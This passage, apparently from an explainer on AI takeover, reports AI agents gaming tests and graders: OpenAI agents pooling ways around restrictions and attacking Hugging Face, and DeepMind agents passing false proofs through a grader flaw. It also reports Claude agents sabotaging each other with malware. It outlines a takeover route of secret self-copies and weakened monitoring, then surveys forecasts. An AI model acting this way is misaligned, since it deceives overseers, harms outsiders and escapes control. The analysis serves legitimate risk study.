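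Relevant events also occurred outside the dates they examined. OpenAI has reported that agents broke further into its own systems after 13 July, and a later wave of agents rediscovered the message board and began signing their messages. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that in mid-June, agents calling themselves OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on a German wiki. They had permission to read the internet but not to write on it, and they used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. Their aim was similar to that of the agents in July, but they did far less harm.

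### DeepMind's 100 mathematicians

Google DeepMind researchers asked 100 agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, from easy exercises to unsolved problems. From the start, the agents had a public bulletin board, private messages and a shared library that automatically stored every proof the grading program accepted. All ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core instructions, and according to the technology site tbreak, the researchers told them they were peers at a scientific conference. In the instructions, the researchers forbade cheating and told the agents that the system would detect it and give no credit.

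The agents solved 37 problems honestly in the first 57 minutes. Then, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one of them found a flaw in the grading program that let false proofs through. Other agents looking for good methods found its false proofs in the library and copied the trick. Within another 27 minutes, the grading program had accepted proofs for the remaining 34 problems, including the unsolved ones.

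The agents fell into four groups:

- 9% used the flaw without hesitation.
- 5% refused at first and then used it.
- 24% refused and protested.
- 62% never noticed, and went on trying to prove things until there were no problems left.

Among the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, the objectors outnumbered the cheats by 24 to 14. They still lost, because they had less than half an hour and could not remove a false proof from the library, dispute a claim or penalise another agent. They also sent complaints to a feedback channel that they thought reached the organisers, but nobody was reading it during the run. One objector stopped work until the organisers restored honesty, which did not hinder the cheats. Another posted a public warning, reported the flaw and quit.

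The rules of the contest also favoured the cheats. Once an agent submitted an accepted proof, the problem closed to everyone else, so honest agents lost problems they were still working on. Some gave up after this happened repeatedly. Others saw that cheats went unpunished and decided that the warning in their instructions was a bluff. A few agents used the flaw while also advising the organisers on how to repair it.

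The researchers blame the design of the institution more than the agents' values. They think such a community needs graduated penalties and ways to settle disputes, drawing on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how people manage shared resources. They also note that the channels that spread the cheating let other agents see it and protest. According to tbreak, the split between cheats and objectors appeared again in independent runs, which makes a fluke less likely.

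But the experiment may overstate how readily agents police one another. At least one objector guessed that the researchers had planted the unsolved problems to test its honesty, and an agent that suspects a test has a reason to behave better than it otherwise would.

### Why one group objected and the other did not

A quarter of DeepMind's agents protested, while the investigators of the July attack describe only one that refused outright. The models were different, and the July agents were running with some of their usual restraints on hacking switched off. How agents joined each group probably mattered too. DeepMind put all 100 of its agents in the same community. As Anderson notes, OpenAI's agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so few honest agents joined.

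The two cases also differed in who was harmed. In DeepMind's contest, every false proof took a problem away from the other agents, so honest agents had their own reason to object. On OpenAI's board, each agent had its own task, and one agent's success did not hurt the others. Most of the harm fell on outsiders, chiefly Hugging Face and its users, who had no say in the discussion. Many of the agents that objected in DeepMind's contest appealed to honesty, not to their own losses, so self-interest can't fully explain their objections. Even so, the comparison suggests that a community of AIs might develop rules against cheating its own members well before it developed rules against harming people. The same concern applies to Hanson's hope that AIs' property law would cover people.

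### Was July more than halfway to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, thinks the July attack was a major warning. Speaking for herself, she wrote that it felt more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In those cases, a single agent would typically edit a test so that it passed, or open a file of answers. In July, more than a thousand agents ran research projects that outlasted the agents working on them.

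Cotra expects that any AI takeover would happen through an AI company. Agents would first set up secret copies of themselves on the company's computers, which she thinks they may be able to do within about six months. They could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models as they appeared. As the company handed more of its work to AIs, the group would come to control it, and by then governments and armed forces might depend on the same systems. The July agents weren't trying to do any of this, but Cotra argues that they could easily have hidden from people if they had cared about doing so.

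Her "halfway" is an impression and depends on what one measures. She mostly compares what agents are inclined to do, such as how many cooperate, how ambitious their aims are and how much they deceive. These changed a great deal in six months. But the July group was a long way from having the power to take over. Its members ran on computers that OpenAI paid for, and when a large part of the group suddenly vanished, the rest never learned why. When Hugging Face cut off access, one of the remaining agents mistook the error for a temporary fault and decided to wait.

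Anderson is more cautious, noting that the group kept to an unambitious goal throughout. He wrote before the investigators published their findings and thought the agents wanted answers to their tests, but their actual goal, fooling the scorer, was not much more ambitious. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for these tests, so the attack is weak evidence of what agents could do under ordinary safeguards. Training that taught the agents to defer to one another might be easier to change than a general strategy they had worked out for themselves.

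Yet Anderson also expects later groups to have more ambitious goals, for three reasons. First, agents look for allies when they get stuck, and as they become more capable, only those with difficult aims will get stuck. The July attack supports this, since agents with impossible tasks started the group. Second, an agent with a large aim has more reason to recruit the rest of its group to it. The attack gives little support to this, because the group spent five days on the same goal. Third, groups that survive attempts to remove them will tend to be the persistent and secretive ones. The erased message board is weak evidence for this. New agents rebuilt it, but there is no sign that they were more ambitious than the old ones.

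Cotra and Anderson both think these agents had a small goal and that later agents may have larger ones. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to the speed of the change, though two points in time are not enough to establish a trend.

### What this means for the two forecasts

Neither group had a ruler. No agent could punish another, shut it down or control what it read. But an ambitious agent could have exploited the July group's willingness to help. Hundreds of agents accepted work from strangers, sometimes harming their own runs, because of a message that anyone could have written. The main coordinator used this willingness to pursue a goal that the others already shared. If it had wanted something else, it might have got a lot of help before anyone noticed, or the others might have ignored it once its requests stopped being useful to them.

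The group itself does not seem to have acted as a single ruler either, although about 95% of the July agents ran on the same model. Under the test that Arbel and colleagues propose, agents begin to look like one agent when they will give up their own success for one another's. The July agents instead quarrelled, impersonated each other and overwrote each other's work. They also had no agreement that would have merged them into one agent, and nothing held them together once they stopped needing the same thing.

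Agents with conflicting goals can turn on each other quickly. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic told several Claude agents to convert the same shared program into different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some used self-copying malware for sabotage. Anthropic has also observed that agents cooperate well when one can use another like a tool, but have trouble treating each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. The July group's harmony may therefore be more typical of agents that share a problem than of AIs in general.

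The agents' concerns came from people. OpenAI wrote the instructions and chose the test, and the agents' reasoning was full of guesses about what the scorer would accept. Nearly all their work was aimed at the score, though occasionally an agent did work that helped only the group, which is perhaps how a separate agenda would begin. Those who expect AI communities to pursue their own concerns can also point to how eagerly the agents turned to one another. Several expressed great excitement at finding the board, and they soon spent much of their effort on the group's projects, whereas most of Moltbook's agents barely replied to each other.

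The July agents behaved much as forecasters expect indifferent AIs to behave towards outsiders. They had nothing against Hugging Face, which just seemed to have something useful. But they were not completely indifferent, since they sometimes recognised that an action was wrong and occasionally held back. This is a small, real example of the slight concern for people that Christiano hopes might be enough to protect them. It prevented one improper email to a researcher, though the agent that vetoed the email probably took part in the attack.

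## How likely do forecasters think each outcome is?

Few people have published a probability that one AI, as opposed to many, will end up in control, and their estimates vary widely. Among safety researchers surveyed in 2020, the typical estimate was that if AI had caused a catastrophe, there was about a 10% chance that a single AI was the cause. In February 2025, a few dozen forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a singleton a 50% chance, which fell to 33% by that November. One researcher gives a 75% chance that a single superintelligence will outgrow every government. These are estimates of different things, so averaging them would make no sense.

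### What researchers thought in 2020

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports the views of researchers at organisations that work on AI safety and governance. The survey went to 135 researchers in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and 75 answered. It asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to say how likely it was that each of five scenarios had been the cause. Two of the scenarios come from Christiano's 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*.

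| Scenario | What goes wrong | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 16% |
| *What Failure Looks Like*, part 2 | Many AIs learn in training to seek influence, and people permanently lose theirs | 16% |
| *What Failure Looks Like*, part 1 | Many AIs pursue things that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, instead of what people want | 18% |
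| War | People fight a war that AI has made possible or worse | 15% to 18% |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe | 15% to 18% |
| Other | Anything else | 25% |

The averages add up to more than 100%, presumably because respondents were supposed to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. The medians were lower, at 10% to 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other".

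Although these averages are similar, individual answers varied widely. A quarter of the answers for "Superintelligence" were 5% or less, and a quarter were 20% or more. For every scenario, at least one person answered 70% or higher. Respondents also had little confidence in their own numbers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds for a fair die).

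The survey also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues caution that these respondents may just have decided that something else was likely to go wrong first, rather than come to doubt the argument for a sudden takeover.

Three of the scenarios involve AIs taking control, and one AI's share of their combined average is

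16 / (16 + 16 + 18) = 32%

This is only a rough guide, since some of the "other" scenarios were variations on these three. If everything under "other" were takeover by many AIs, the share for takeover by one AI would fall to 16/75, or about 21%. If it were all takeover by one AI, that share would rise to 41/75, or about 55%.

### Speed and number are separate questions

The survey's only single-AI scenario is also its only sudden one. A few months after the survey came out, *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) treated suddenness and the number of AIs separately. It sorted seven published stories by whether AI ability jumps suddenly, whether one AI or many take over, and how the AIs came to have the wrong goals. Developers may have rewarded the wrong thing in training, or an AI may have learned a goal that differs from what they rewarded.

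| | One AI takes over | Many AIs take over |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden jump** | An AI becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's | Several AIs become superintelligent within months and divide the Earth and the space above it into sectors |
| **Gradual progress** | One of many widely used AIs buys more hardware, improves itself and pulls ahead of the rest | Both parts of *What Failure Looks Like*; a story by Christiano in which AIs make the world look good to their overseers by controlling the sensors; Critch's production web |

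The 2020 survey had no scenario in which one AI wins slowly, so a researcher who expected that could only choose "other". The 32% figure may therefore be too low. Five of the seven stories in the table have many AIs in control, but the table only shows what people had been writing about, so it isn't evidence for either outcome.

Clarke and Martin also left aside how much the AIs would cooperate after taking over. A story like *AI 2027*, in which two AIs replace themselves with one successor, therefore fits one category at the start and the other at the end.

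Later classifications have mostly dropped the question of whether there would be one AI or many. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes catastrophes by pace, contrasting abrupt ones with those that build up through many smaller disruptions. CFG's *The future of AI* addresses whether one actor or several will develop advanced AI, but a single developer could run a community of AIs.

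*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) includes both a sudden takeover by one AI and a gradual handover to many in its "extinction doctrine". It reproduces risk estimates from a Wikipedia list, including 50% from both Christiano and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and over 95% from Yudkowsky. These estimates don't distinguish between one AI being in charge and many.

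### Newer figures

The most direct question is Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023), which offers a multipolar world as the alternative. In February 2025, the 54 people who had answered it gave a combined forecast of 50%, and Metaculus showed a range of 17% to 74%. By November, 59 people had answered and the forecast had fallen to 33%. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so a few active users can substantially change the combined forecast of a small group. A singleton in Bostrom's sense could also be a government that people control, so the forecast is not only about rule by an AI.

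In *My Answers to the Big Questions* (Anthis, 2021), a web page last updated in March 2026, the social scientist Jacy Reese Anthis gives a 75% chance that there will be only one superintelligence for long enough that it becomes more powerful than any single government. Such an AI might still lose to several governments acting together, and it would not necessarily be harmful. Anthis also gives a 70% chance that human-level AI will not lead to the extinction of human society. Because the two estimates add up to 145%, they imply at least a 45% chance that one AI becomes more powerful than any single government and human society survives.

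The figure was 65% until February 2023, then 70% until November 2024. Anthis attributes both increases to a growing belief that advanced AI will arrive soon. This is a weak reason, because earlier arrival doesn't favour one ruler if the leader's rivals are also early. Earlier arrival would matter if fast progress also increased the leader's advantage, but that is a separate claim.

Users of Manifold, a site where people bet play money, gave Anthis's prediction a 64% chance in a small market called *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*. Much of the discussion was about what would count. One user imagined two AIs that were each superhuman in different fields, neither able to rule alone. Anthis replied that a superintelligence has to be general, since otherwise today's specialised programs might qualify.

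Several other forecasts come close to the question without answering it:

- Metaculus' *will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* asks about the situation five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as people across the board. The forecast in October 2024 was 7%, from 32 people. A dominant company is not a ruling AI, though it could be one's first step.
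- On the same site, 168 forecasters gave a 1% chance in July 2026 that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. Metaculus did not ask them what would have killed everyone, and AIs could also rule without killing anyone.
- Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) gave 18% to a world called "Paperclipalypse" in February 2025. According to the description in *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, a betting market on the same five worlds, this covers AIs that oppose human existence as well as AIs whose indifference wipes people out.
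- Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gives a 20% chance that the first AIs people could no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. That covers one AI and many alike.
- Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, asked readers whether multipolar worlds would compete away more than 90% of the value that would otherwise survive. A reader could agree strongly while thinking such worlds unlikely.

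No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to ask AI experts directly whether one AI or many would rule. Schmidhuber's forecast that AI communities will be occupied with their own concerns also seems to have no published probability. Cotra's remark that the July attack felt more than halfway to a takeover is not a probability. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate a 92% chance of a single ruler, but only for an example with assumed delays.

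### Splitting the estimate in two

A forecast of an AI overlord combines two judgements:

P(one AI rules) = P(AIs gain control) × P(one AI holds control, if AIs gain it)

Most published estimates of AI risk concern something like the first judgement. The table uses invented numbers for two imaginary forecasters to show what such estimates can hide.

| Invented numbers | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
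|---|---|---|
| AIs gain control | 20% | 20% |
| One AI holds control, if AIs gain it | 80% | 10% |
| **One AI rules** | **16%** | **2%** |
| **Many AIs rule** | **4%** | **18%** |

A and B would give the same answer to a survey about total risk, but A thinks a single ruler is eight times as likely as B does. If one laboratory got far ahead, A would be alarmed, but B might welcome the lead if it slowed the race.

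The answer also depends on the date. Suppose B thinks that half of all ruling groups of AIs would eventually merge into one. Half of the groups' 90% share would then move to the single AI, raising its share from 10% to 55% and B's probability of an overlord from 2% to 11%. If the question didn't specify a year, B could honestly give either probability.

Forecasters disagree widely about the first judgement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. According to FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, half were worried about AI and half were sceptical, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. The worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while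 the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

The estimate in the 2020 survey was 16% for "Superintelligence" as the cause of such a catastrophe, if one happened. Multiplying this by each group's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe gives about 3% for the worried group and 0.02%, or one in 5,000, for the sceptics. Neither group made this calculation, and it leaves out slow takeovers by one AI and any overlord that treats people well.

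Most of the disagreement seems to be about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. FRI's two groups differ by a factor of about 170 on that question, while the upper and lower quartiles for "Superintelligence" in the 2020 survey differ by a factor of four. The contrast would probably be smaller in a representative sample, because FRI chose people who disagreed strongly, while the survey went to people who mostly worked in the same small field.

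### How far to trust these numbers

The samples are small, and the people in them chose to take part. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that people who found the subject silly may not have returned earlier surveys of AI experts. Of the 135 researchers sent the 2020 survey, 60 didn't reply. Newer panels have similar problems. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports on a panel of 14 researchers, and one reader counted about five who mainly study the welfare of animals or digital minds.

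The scenarios also overlap. A war could give one AI the chance to take over, or many influence-seeking AIs could leave a single winner. In the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, its authors accepted this criticism and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had also meant "catastrophe due to AI" to include disasters that better use of AI would have prevented, such as a nuclear war that a well-designed AI could have stopped, but they admitted that respondents might not have realised this.

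Nobody has a track record on this question. A weather forecaster who says "30%" hundreds of times can check whether it rained on about 30% of those days, but people will find out who rules after advanced AI at most once. Metaculus doesn't plan to settle its singleton question until 2050. Betting markets are usually trusted because accurate bettors make money, but that reason is weaker here because someone who correctly bet on a single AI ruler might not be able to collect.

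Finally, the forecasts depend on how people count AIs. The survey contrasted "a single AI system" with "multiple AIs", but a takeover by 300,000 copies of one model could go under either heading, depending on whether a respondent counts each copy or treats them as one AI because they share a goal. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the probability given to the two scenarios with many AIs was for copies of one model working towards the same goal. Counting those copies as one AI would raise the single-AI share of takeover probability from 32% to 66%, without any change in what respondents expect to happen.
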